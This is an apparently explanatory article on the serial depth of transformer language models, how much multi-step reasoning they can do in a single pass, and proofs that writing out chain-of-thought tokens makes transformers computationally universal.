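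Sheffield and colleagues changed the rules slightly, so that any function of two 32-bit numbers counts as one operation. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, they give this approximation:

Depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

With 100 layers, a width of 9,100 and 10,000 tokens of text, the serial depth is 100 · (56 + 14 + 17) = 8,700 operations. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights but adds only 400 operations to the depth, or 5%.

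The formula also shows how little one elementary operation achieves. It gives 63 operations per layer for the networks that Merrill and Sabharwal trained, which had a width of 512, at 1,024 tokens. Those networks needed 4.8 more layers for each doubling of the input length, so one round of merging took about 300 operations. The number of thoughts that fit into a single pass is therefore far smaller than 11,662.

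### Slow growth, and a statement about Astra

Sheffield and colleagues found that the serial depth of open-weight models closely follows their number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. None of the models that reason in written text had a depth above 17,000 operations, and the researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Kimi K3 is a recent exception to the slow growth, partly because its recurrent form of attention adds depth within each layer. DeepSeek's V4-Pro also has a high measured depth for its number of layers, but the researchers attribute this to a flaw in their measure, which fully counts some long chains of operations that each take very little compute.

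OpenAI doesn't publish the number of layers in its models. The best evidence is a remark by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The remark appears to come from his X post about Astra's looped layers, a post that Kahn covered. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) dates the post to Wednesday, September 2, and quotes its warning against "a race into unmonitorability". 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese article on Astra's design, reports the warning and the GPT-4 comparison together, but places them after the model's launch on September 3.

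The statement is less informative than it sounds, because OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's depth either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* guesses that modern frontier models have around 100 layers. If GPT-4 had 100, Astra's depth could be the equivalent of 50 to 200 layers. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, the statement would still be true even if Astra were two or three times as deep as those models.

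How much a factor of two matters depends on the task. Going from 100 layers to 200 raises the guaranteed number of cup swaps from 8.4 million to 281 trillion, far more than any prompt could hold. On a chain of lookups that can't be prepared in advance, the same doubling takes the network from about 100 lookups to about 200.

### Does a model start afresh at each token?

At each new token, attention in a transformer reads what the layer below produced at all the earlier tokens. Critics are therefore wrong when they say, as they sometimes do, that the model's working memory is wiped after every token and that it must start again from the written text alone. Software normally stores the keys and values from earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Recomputing them from the same text would give the same numbers, apart from rounding, so the cache saves time without giving the model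 any extra information.

The feed-forward step produces a wide set of intermediate numbers, but later tokens can read only the narrower vector that it passes on. A later token that needed the intermediate numbers would have to recompute them. This takes extra work but adds very little depth, because the step is only a couple of operations deep apart from the sums.

Reading earlier results still doesn't lengthen the longest path. Suppose a 93-layer model is processing a detective novel and, at the sentence that disproves the butler's alibi, infers by layer 40 that he lied. Every later token can use this result from layer 41 on, which leaves 53 layers for conclusions that build on it, whether they come at the next word or 300 pages later. If layer 60 at some later token infers his motive, 33 layers remain for whatever follows from the motive. More text gives the model more facts and more parallel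 computation, but it doesn't restore the layers already used.

In a recurrent network, by contrast, the state can move from one token to the next without going up a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the longest path at about L + T steps for L layers and T tokens. With 93 layers and 100,000 tokens, that would be over 100,000 steps instead of 93.

### The hundred-step rule

People can do a lot with little serial depth. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, yet a person can recognize a face or understand a spoken word in a few hundred milliseconds. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard concluded that the brain must do these tasks in fewer than about a hundred successive steps, so it must do most of the computation in parallel. Their argument became known as the hundred-step rule.

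Sutskever made a similar argument in December 2024, in a talk at the NeurIPS conference about his 2014 work. He said that a big network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, because neurons are slow and can fire only a few times in that span. He had chosen ten layers because that was how many his team knew how to train at the time.

If one layer corresponds to one step in the brain, Kimi K3's 93 layers match about a third of a second of brain activity by Feldman and Ballard's figures, and almost a full second by Sutskever's. A single pass should then be enough for tasks people can do at a glance, but there is no reason to expect it to be enough for tasks that take them an hour.

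The correspondence is loose, though. One layer can pick out a single token from a hundred thousand and copy information from it, which no neuron does in a few milliseconds. But a neuron combines signals from thousands of others and is more complicated than a unit in an artificial network. The argument also shows at most that some shallow network could do what people do quickly. It doesn't establish how wide that network would have to be or whether training would find the weights.

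The brain can also continue past a hundred steps because its connections run in loops. Someone who thinks about a problem for an hour goes through about 360,000 steps of ten milliseconds, and each step can build on the full state of the brain a moment earlier. In a standard transformer, only one new token passes from the last layer back to the first.

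## What can current models do without writing out steps?

Researchers must keep a model from writing anything down first to test how much reasoning it can do in a single pass. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff (2025) gave models 4,000 reasoning problems in English and had them indicate the right solution by the language of their reply's first token. The models could do this, so some reasoning happens before the first token appears. But scores on such a test don't measure how many dependent steps a pass allows, because nobody knows how many steps an ordinary reasoning problem takes.

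### Tracing a path

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) avoided this problem in *The Depth Ceiling* by using the path-star puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan had used. Here the model only has to name the first node on the path to the goal, but it must follow the links to do reliably better than guessing. The number of steps is the number of nodes on each path after the central one, so the earlier example (7 → 66 → 23 → 90 → 15) has four.

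The researchers counted a model as able to handle a path length if it beat guessing for at least one number of paths, with less than a one in 100,000 chance that the result was luck. This test is generous, since a model can pass while getting many puzzles wrong. They turned off GPT-5.4's hidden chain of thought.

| Model | Preparation | Most steps in a single pass |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
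| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | None | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

In the test, GPT-5.4 (March 2026 version) could take one more step without preparation than GPT-4o (August 2024 version). But larger models were much better at handling many paths at once. For instance, the small transformer failed on ten paths of three steps, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved them perfectly.

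Too few layers can't be the main reason for this ceiling. A network with a few dozen layers could take far more than seven steps by following one link per layer, and adding layers to the small transformer didn't help. Models trained on five-step puzzles also beat guessing on puzzles of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers learned to take at least 15 steps in a single pass, because their training mixed short paths with long ones and they didn't have to find the whole chain of lookups at once.

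The fine-tuned models' mistakes also suggest that they worked backward from the goal. On paths longer than those they had trained on, they often named a node that was on the correct path but wasn't the first one, apparently because they stopped too soon. For Qwen 2.5-7B, 95% of the errors on these longer paths were of this kind.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained models to write the path backward before answering. These models solved 20-step puzzles, the longest tested, after only 20 weight updates.

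Path-star puzzles offer no clues that would let a model get part of the way, whereas real problems often do. The result for GPT-5.4 is also a lower limit on what it can do, because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune that model. The result may not carry over to GPT-6 Astra, which applies some of its layers more than once.

### Knowing both facts

Questions about the real world often require chains of lookups too. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, by Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, gives the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete it, a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall who his mother was. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Wonder the bridge entity.

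A wrong answer is informative only if the model knows the separate facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, therefore asked two open models each multi-hop question and also every single-hop question it contained. Their counts give the following success rates on multi-hop questions for which the model knew every fact:

| Hops | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | Llama 3, 8 billion weights |
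|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 59% |
| 3 | 27% | 41% |
| 4 | 19% | 41% |

Both models are small and old by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's best systems. Still, Llama 3 failed two in five of the questions that only required combining two facts it knew.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a likely cause by training an eight-layer transformer on made-up facts. Suppose the network has learned that Ann's teacher is Bob and that Bob's boss is Carol, and someone asks for the boss of Ann's teacher. The network identifies Bob by layer 5, so it has to find his boss in layers 6 to 8. But when it learned about Bob's boss, Bob's name was in the input, and the lower layers learned to retrieve Carol from it. The upper layers learned only to pass her name on to the output. The fact about Bob's boss is therefore stored below the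 layers where it is now needed, and information can't travel back down.

The training data contained some two-hop questions. If a fact had served as the second hop in one of them, the network could eventually use it in new combinations. But if the network had seen the fact only on its own, accuracy on new combinations stayed near chance however long training continued. When the researchers made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, the network could apply the same knowledge at both depths, and the failures largely disappeared.

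This suggests that a standard transformer has to learn a fact more than once to use it at several depths. An experiment on real language models supports the idea. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Biran and colleagues took a vector from a late layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the network continue from there. This corrected up to 66% of the answers the model had got wrong.

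A correct answer doesn't prove that the network took every step. Take the question "What language do people speak in the country where the author of *Les Misérables* was born?" A model could guess the answer from the French title without working out who the author was. Liu and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts by inserting a model's internal vectors into a second prompt, which made the model put their content into words. In Llama 3, which has 32 layers, they could on average read the final answer to a four-hop question from about layer 4, at the question's last token. The first bridge entity, which the answer should depend on, appeared only between layers 5 and 6, at the token that names the question's subject.

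They conclude that the network recalls many associated facts at once and that later layers select among them. The effect was stronger in the weaker model and on questions with more hops, and absent from two-hop questions. It may also explain why Llama 3 did no worse on four hops than on three. The path puzzles are therefore better evidence about depth than factual questions, whose answers a model can guess from the wording.

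### A hundred dots

Adding meaningless tokens to the prompt offers another way to study single passes. Brauer and colleagues put a row of dots, or the numbers from one upward, between a question and the place for its answer. They did this with two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question:

- one fact and a sum: the age at which Mozart died, plus 93
- two facts and a sum: the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon
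- a two-hop question about spelling: the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana
- a system of equations: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?

| Question | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| One fact and a sum | 54% → 72% | |
| Two facts and a sum | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Two hops and a letter | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
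| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while the same numbers or letters in scrambled order helped less. Filler before the question had no effect, as expected, because the model's computation on those tokens can't use a question that comes after them.

Filler tokens such as dots add a lot of computation. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion weights per token, which takes about 74 billion operations, so 100 dots add over seven trillion. But these operations run in parallel and don't add sequential layers. The next token is another dot whatever the top layer computes, so the dots don't carry results back to the bottom of the network as the tokens in a written chain of thought do.

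The equations are the most informative case because each step depends on the one before: 51, 102, 81, 243, 164. Dots almost doubled DeepSeek V3's score on them, but should not have helped much if the model had too few layers for this chain. On the questions it got right only with dots, the model probably already had enough layers but lacked working space, or enough chances to carry out the steps correctly.

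Brauer and colleagues then looked at the model's vectors at the dots. In the sums of two facts, the first number could be read at the first few dots and the second number further along. The total could be read in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the total was not. In the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers as they did without filler, but were spread over more positions. With a real chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

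To test whether the model used this information, the researchers copied what it had stored at the dots in one question into another question. For the equations, 35% of the answers changed, and in 6% of cases the model gave the answer to the question they had copied from.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well on common benchmarks with and without filler. A small transformer did learn to use filler to find three numbers in a list that add up to a given total. This task suits parallel work because the network can check many combinations at once. Brauer and colleagues credit Ryan Greenblatt with discovering that recent commercial models gain from filler without special training.

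The gain varies considerably between models. Qwen 3 480B, which is similar in size to DeepSeek V3, improved only slightly on the spelling questions and not at all on the sums. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested another Qwen model, with 235 billion weights, on products of four-digit numbers. With ten examples in the prompt, the model got 90.6% right without writing out any steps. Adding Fibonacci numbers as filler raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, but adding the names of animals, fruits or colors lowered it almost to zero. Across the study's three tasks, filler gave better results than an immediate answer but worse results than a normal chain of thought.

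The 90.6% is remarkable in itself. Multiplication can in theory be done in constant depth, and this trained model has evidently learned a method that fits within its layers.

### What the layers are doing

Examining the internal activity of larger models confirms that some of them do take intermediate steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated features (patterns of activity that stand for concepts) for Dallas, then features for Texas, and then combined Texas with "capital" to get Austin.

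In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a more general mechanism in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They identified a small set of internal patterns, the J-space, that correspond to things the model is ready to put into words. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that these patterns occupy a band of intermediate layers.

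Claude can use "France" flexibly, whereas the eight-layer network could identify Bob but not his boss. This may be because an enormous and varied training text presents the same facts in many combinations, so the upper layers learn those facts too. Claude apparently doesn't need the J-space for most of what it does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

Deeper models may not use their extra layers for longer chains of reasoning. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly by skipping one layer at a time in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the computations in later layers and at later tokens. Skipping one in the second half affected the prediction of the current token but, except for a few layers at the very top, had almost no effect on later tokens. The second half seems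 mostly to refine the probabilities for the next token.

If a network solved longer problems by doing the extra steps in later layers, it should use those layers more on harder questions. Csordás and colleagues tested 20 examples at each level of difficulty and found no such shift on questions with more hops or on harder mathematics problems. They also tried to predict the vectors in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights from those in one with 1.5 billion. Each layer of the large model matched best with the layer at the same relative depth in the small one. If the large model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, its upper layers should have had no good match. It seems instead to spread the same kinds of computation over more layers.

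So the counts of serial depth in existing models may be about twice what the models use for reasoning. A plausible reason is that the cross-entropy loss rewards exact probabilities at every token, and working these out takes computation, even though someone who wants an answer cares only about the top few candidates. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers on mathematics problems, but didn't train some of them to predict the questions, which are mostly unpredictable. Those models used more of their layers on the answers, and their accuracy on longer multiplications and divisions was 48%, compared with 41% for the others. All the models trained from scratch in this experiment used more depth for later steps, so the transformer architecture doesn't prevent this.

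In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with tighter controls. Their stories describe chains of two to ten family relations and end with a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", which leaves one word to predict. Some larger models arrived at plausible answers several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. Models also generally began to combine information across the story in earlier layers when the chain was longer. The largest model had only 14 billion weights, and the differences were modest, but they are evidence that models' use of depth is not entirely fixed.

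The pattern became clearer after fine-tuning on 1,000 stories. When researchers retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, the models reached the answer in later layers for longer chains, but they lost their ability to write ordinary text and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models given a lighter adjustment to only their attention weights kept both abilities but varied the depth less with chain length. General language use and long chains of reasoning apparently compete for the same layers.

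A model can also output a wrong answer even when the right one ranked first in its earlier layers. On chains of ten relations, the correct word was the leading candidate in the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning up to 50% of the time. By the last layer, this had fallen to 10%, often because the model ranked a fill-in blank higher.

### Better passes or more of them?

One reading of this evidence is that a single pass can do far more than people usually assume. It can multiply four-digit numbers and solve short systems of equations, and a better training scheme lets even small networks follow 15 links. Single passes have also improved in recent models. Without filler or written steps, Kimi K2 got 27% of the two-fact sums and 18% of the equations right, while its successor K2.5, which was trained to reason in writing, got 39% and 31%.

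The other interpretation is that the large gains of recent years came from letting models write out steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions trained further on long chains of thought. The reasoning versions did not use significantly more of their layers in each pass, so deeper computation per token does not explain why they were better at hard problems. The study also found that larger models use about the same share of their layers as smaller ones.

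*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) shows that written steps matter more on harder problems. The study cut off chains of thought early to see whether the model already had the answer. On school-level word problems in English and other widely used languages, the model often had the answer before writing any reasoning. On problems from AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition, early correct answers were largely undetectable.

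The second reading fits the hard problems better. In a single pass, newer models have broader knowledge, do arithmetic more reliably and keep track of more alternatives, but the number of dependent steps they can carry out has grown slowly. In the path puzzles, a fine-tuned GPT-4o managed only two more steps than a transformer with 1.6 million weights. Training sets this limit, so a new method might raise it quickly. For now, a model starting on a difficult problem generally hasn't computed the later steps of its reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict the later steps of a chain of thought from the model's internal vectors. Except on tasks with a regular pattern, such as parity, the top five guesses included the right token more than half the time only for the next two steps.

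## How can writing out steps make a predictor a general computer?

A model can compute the later steps of its reasoning by writing down each result and reading it back. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero, since a written token enters the next pass at the bottom layer. If a network with 93 layers writes 1,000 tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps can run through about 93,000 layers. However, the top layer can pass only one token to the next pass.

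### One token per swap

For the five cups, one token per swap is enough, because a model can have a token for each of the 120 arrangements and write the current one. In the earlier example with three swaps, it writes the tokens for CBADE, CBEDA and CDEBA. Each token depends only on the previous token and the next swap. There are ten possible swaps, so a feed-forward step can cover every case with a table of 1,200 rows. A sequence of n swaps takes n tokens, and the same few layers work for any n.

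When the model writes its 40th token, it must also find the 40th swap in the prompt. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how attention can match these positions and proves that the method works for every regular language. For an input of n symbols, the model writes n + 1 tokens, and the last one gives the answer.

### A tape made of tokens

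A Turing machine has a fixed number of states too, but it has a tape, an endless row of cells with one symbol in each, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. For every combination of state and symbol under the head, a rule determines which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, such machines can carry out any procedure a person could follow mechanically.

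A transformer can't change tokens it has already written, so in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction it records each change to the tape rather than keeping an up-to-date copy in one place. Each token contains the new state, the symbol just written and the direction of the move. As Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize it, the network adds up all the moves so far to find the head's position, then finds the most recent step at which the head was on that cell and reads off the symbol written there. With that symbol and the current state, the network can look up the rule and write the next token.

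A machine with two states, A and B, shows how this works. It starts in state A on a tape of zeros and has four rules:

- In state A, reading 0: write 1, move right, go to state B.
- In state A, reading 1: write 1, move left, go to state B.
- In state B, reading 0: write 1, move left, go to state A.
- In state B, reading 1: write 1, move right, stop.

| Step | State | Head position (sum of moves) | Last visit to this cell | Symbol there | Token written |
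|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | none | 0 | B, 1, right |
| 2 | B | 1 | none | 0 | A, 1, left |
| 3 | A | 0 | step 1 | 1 | B, 1, left |
| 4 | B | −1 | none | 0 | A, 1, left |
| 5 | A | −2 | none | 0 | B, 1, right |
| 6 | B | −1 | step 4 | 1 | stop, 1, right |

Before step 6, the moves are +1, −1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to −1, so the head is one cell to the left of where it started. The head was last there at step 4, when the machine wrote a 1. The machine now reads that 1 in state B, and the rule for that case is to stop. The tape has four 1s in a row, although no single token contains the whole tape.

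Attention computes averages rather than sums, which complicates the first part of this procedure. If the head is on cell 6 after 20 tokens and again after 40, the average move is 0.3 the first time and 0.15 the second, and the network has to treat both averages as the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal pair each average with 1 divided by the number of tokens, which gives (0.3, 0.05) and (0.15, 0.025). Both pairs are in the ratio 6 to 1, so layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length, turns them into the same vector. (The actual vectors also contain the negatives of both numbers, so that they average zero.) The network compares two such vectors by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products. The result is exactly 1 if the cells are the same and less if they differ.

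The margin can be tiny. The comparison gives 0.9997 for cells 6 and 7, and falls short of 1 by about half a trillionth for cells 1,000 and 1,001. The construction uses averaging attention, which puts all its weight on the highest score however small the margin. A second term in the score breaks ties in favor of the latest visit.

With this method, simulating t steps of a Turing machine takes t tokens, plus the tokens for writing out the result. Besides averaging attention, the theorem assumes that numbers have precision proportional to the logarithm of the total number of prompt and written tokens. It also assumes that attention at each position covers earlier positions but not the position itself, and that the network can normalize a selected part of a vector instead of the whole. These last two features differ slightly from standard practice, but neither would be hard to build.

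*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) had already given the first simulation of this kind. Its network was an encoder-decoder, the original form of the transformer, in which one stack of layers reads the input and another produces the output. It needed only one encoder layer and three decoder layers. For a machine with 15 states and two symbols, each vector would have about 50 numbers. But the proof puts no limit on how many digits each number can have, because the network uses the numbers to store positions on an unlimited tape. The paper also proves that this transformer is no longer computationally universal if the number of digits is fixed.

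### How many tokens for which problems

The power of the loop depends on how many tokens the model may write before it answers. The known results form a ladder:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems the model can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Multiplying two numbers |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 | The same |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and anything a Turing machine can do in about n steps | Tracking five cups |
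| Proportional to n² | Anything a Turing machine can do in about n² steps | Deciding whether a path links two points in a graph |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Deciding whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute | Running any program |

The logarithmic row may seem surprising, since even a few tokens let the network use all its layers again. Li and colleagues explain it by counting the possible chains of thought. Suppose the input has 1,024 symbols and the model writes ten yes-or-no tokens. There are only 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit can check all of them at once. For each chain, it checks whether every token is the one the transformer would write after the preceding tokens. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. Checking every chain makes the circuit about a thousand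 times larger but adds only a constant to its depth. A larger vocabulary allows more chains, but their number is still polynomial in the input length n.

This argument assumes fixed-point numbers with logarithmic precision. With a constant number of bits, the limit is AC0 instead. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier proved a looser limit, the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n. Ten tokens could still help a real model despite these results. TC0 allows any constant depth, so the theory doesn't distinguish 93 layers from 930, though a model might well need the extra layers.

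A transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, because it and a Turing machine can simulate each other. The transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, and the Turing machine carries out the transformer's arithmetic. For n input tokens and t written ones, the Turing machine compares at most (n + t)² pairs of tokens, and each comparison takes little time, so the total time is polynomial in n if t is. Writing out steps therefore does not make every problem tractable. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial number of tokens is enough to solve the logic puzzles that Lin and colleagues used to show the limits of prediction.

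When the number of tokens is unlimited, nobody can know in general how many a computation will take. The two-state machine in the example stops after six steps, the maximum for two-state, two-symbol machines that start on a blank tape and eventually stop. With five states, the maximum is 47,176,870 steps. A universal model therefore can't work with a token budget based only on the input's length. It needs a special token to mark the end, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note.

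Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that even a slightly longer chain of thought lets transformers solve strictly more problems. For example, some problems with inputs of length n can't be solved with a number of tokens proportional to n², but can be solved with n^2.02. Unlike most limits on a single pass, this result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

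The proof starts from a 1965 theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Translating from tokens to machine steps and back loses some efficiency, so a direct argument shows only that, for an input of length n, more problems can be solved with n⁹ tokens than with n. Le and colleagues narrow this gap by adding meaningless symbols to the input, which makes the same number of tokens smaller relative to the input's length. If every problem solvable with n^1.01 tokens were also solvable with n, this padding would show the same for n^1.02 and n^1.01, and so on up to n⁹, which contradicts the direct argument. The result applies only to chains of tokens at least as long as the input, and it shows that problems needing the extra tokens exist without showing that those problems are important.

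### One gate per token

Li and colleagues reached similar conclusions by simulating circuits instead of Turing machines. The model evaluates one gate per token, so a circuit with T gates takes T tokens, however deep it is. Suppose a circuit has two inputs. The first gate reverses the first input, and the second gate computes the AND of that result and the second input. For the inputs 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the first gate and then 1 for the second. At each step, attention fetches the values that the gate needs, and the feed-forward layer combines them.

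Their construction uses softmax attention and a constant number of bits per number, as real models do. But the vector that marks each position in the text must also specify which gate the network computes next. These vectors contain the circuit's wiring, so they need more entries as the text gets longer, in proportion to log n. The theorem also allows an entirely different network for each input length. With a polynomial number of tokens, such networks can solve every problem in P/poly, which is larger than P only because someone can build hints for each length into the weights.

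Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 7, which parallel circuits can do easily. The others were composing rearrangements of five objects, evaluating circuits, and repeated squaring. In repeated squaring, the model starts with a number and keeps squaring it, each time taking the remainder after division by a prime. Starting from 5 with the prime 23, the sequence is 5, 2, 4, 16, 3, 9.

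They compared networks that wrote out the intermediate results with networks that answered immediately. A written chain also gives a network more to learn from, which alone could explain an advantage, so the team added a control in which training supplied the same intermediate results as targets but the network couldn't read them back. On the rearrangements, only the networks that wrote out their steps did well. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than picking one of five numbers at random. On all three serial tasks, networks that wrote out their steps were also more accurate than the control, by a large margin when the networks were shallow. With written steps, even a network with one layer could do the repeated squaring.

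The squaring task is the weakest evidence of the three. When the modulus is prime, a shortcut from number theory reduces the number of steps considerably, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't fully meet the conditions under which researchers believe the task is serial. The rearrangements don't have this problem, and their results agree closely with the theory.

### Counting instead of looking up

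The earlier simulations of Turing machines use hard or averaging attention instead of softmax. The correct tape cell may score only very slightly higher than another, as with cells 1,000 and 1,001. Softmax would then spread its weight almost evenly over both cells unless the network multiplied its scores by an enormous factor.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the lookup by simulating a counter machine, which stores whole numbers in a few counters instead of using a tape. At each step, the machine can add to or subtract from a counter and test whether it is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can. They suit softmax attention because a transformer can count tokens by spreading its attention evenly.

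In this construction, each written token names the rule the machine has just applied. To find the value of a counter, the network counts how often each rule appears in the text and multiplies by how much that rule changes the counter. For example, a model can decide whether a text contains an even number of a's by repeatedly subtracting two. This problem, called parity, is very hard for transformers to solve in a single pass. If there are six a's, the model writes the subtraction token three times. The count is then 6 − 2 · 3 = 0, and the model writes the token for "even". With five a's, the count goes from 1 to −1, no rule applies, and the model rejects the text.

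Counting is enough when the order of the letters doesn't matter, but it retains too little about their order to recognize palindromes such as "abba". Jiang and colleagues proved that their basic model can't recognize them even with unlimited written steps. They solved the problem with a relative positional encoding, which adjusts the attention scores based on the positions of both tokens. The same encoding works for every Turing machine.

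With this encoding, the model can turn a text into numbers by making the text longer. For the input "bba", 001 marks the position of the a, and 110 marks the positions of the b's. The model writes filler tokens until the length of the whole text, in binary, is one or more 1s, then a 0, then 001. That happens at length 17 (10001). The model marks that position and continues to length 22 (10110) for the b's. The counter machine can then work with 17 and 22, which together encode the entire input.

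This is hopelessly inefficient for longer inputs. A text of 20 letters requires more than two million tokens before the actual computation starts, and one of 100 letters requires more than 10³⁰. The theorem also assumes that the network multiplies its attention scores by log n and that some of its units can switch abruptly between 0 and 1. It establishes that softmax is no barrier in principle, but Jiang and colleagues left open how many tokens softmax transformers need for a given problem. (On arithmetic tasks with suitable encodings, small transformers that they trained on inputs of up to 100 symbols remained at least 99.7% accurate up to 300.)

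### A universal machine on Gemini

In all these proofs, researchers choose the weights by hand. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, asked whether an existing language model could act as a general computer given only a prompt. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model now several generations old.

In ordinary use, a real model's next token depends on at most the last N tokens, where N is the size of its context window. The number of possible sequences of N tokens is finite, so if the model always picks the most probable token, the same N tokens must eventually recur, and from then on the model repeats itself forever. A Turing machine need not do this, because it can always use more tape.

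Schuurmans and colleagues therefore changed how the text advances. An outside program keeps the full string, which can be much longer than the window. The model reads the first N symbols, the program adds the output to the far end of the string, and the window moves forward by one symbol. The string acts as memory because the symbols in between are stored until the window reaches them. If the whole text fits in the window, this is the same as ordinary generation. With longer text it differs, because the output goes at the end of the string, while training teaches a model to predict what comes right after the window.

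The result is a Lag system, a type of abstract computer that Hao Wang described in 1963. Each of its rules specifies what to append when the string begins with certain symbols, and after each step the first symbol disappears. Suppose the string is a b c* d, where the star marks the current position on a tape, and the goal is to move the star one place to the left. Three kinds of rules, each of which looks at the first two symbols, are enough. If neither has the star, the system copies the first symbol to the end. If the second has it, the copy of the first gets a star. If the first has it, the copy loses the star. The string changes as follows:

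a b c* d → b c* d a → c* d a b* → d a b* c

The letters are in the same order around the ring, and the star has moved from c to b. Moving the star to the right is much harder, because a rule reads two neighboring symbols but can rewrite only the left one. The paper's construction sends a fast signal and a slow one leftward around the ring, and the slow one eventually reaches the right-hand neighbor. For a string of n symbols, a move to the left takes n − 1 steps and a move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1. With 1,000 symbols, that is 999 steps to move left and about a billion to move right.

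The team then translated a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols. Each rule reads two symbols and appends one or two. Appending two lengthens the string, which gives the machine more tape. If every rule appended only one, the machine could never use more space than it started with and would not be universal. The decoding method therefore lets the model produce one or two symbols before the window moves.

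To test whether Gemini could apply the rules, Schuurmans and colleagues developed a single system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before each input. They report that with this prompt the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly. Every step of every computation uses one of these rules, so getting each right once is enough, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input. They ensured this in principle by always taking the most probable token. On real hardware, small rounding differences could occasionally change an output, and one wrong symbol could ruin a long computation.

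An earlier result by Schuurmans relied on an external memory and a program that interpreted the model's output, so it was unclear how much of the computing the model did. In the 2024 version, the outside program only moves the window and appends symbols, though it still provides the unlimited memory.

### What universality is worth

These results show that for any computable task, some transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it, given enough written tokens and memory, even if the task may be impossible in a single pass. If the processes behind human thought are computable, then some program reproduces them, and such a transformer could in principle run it.

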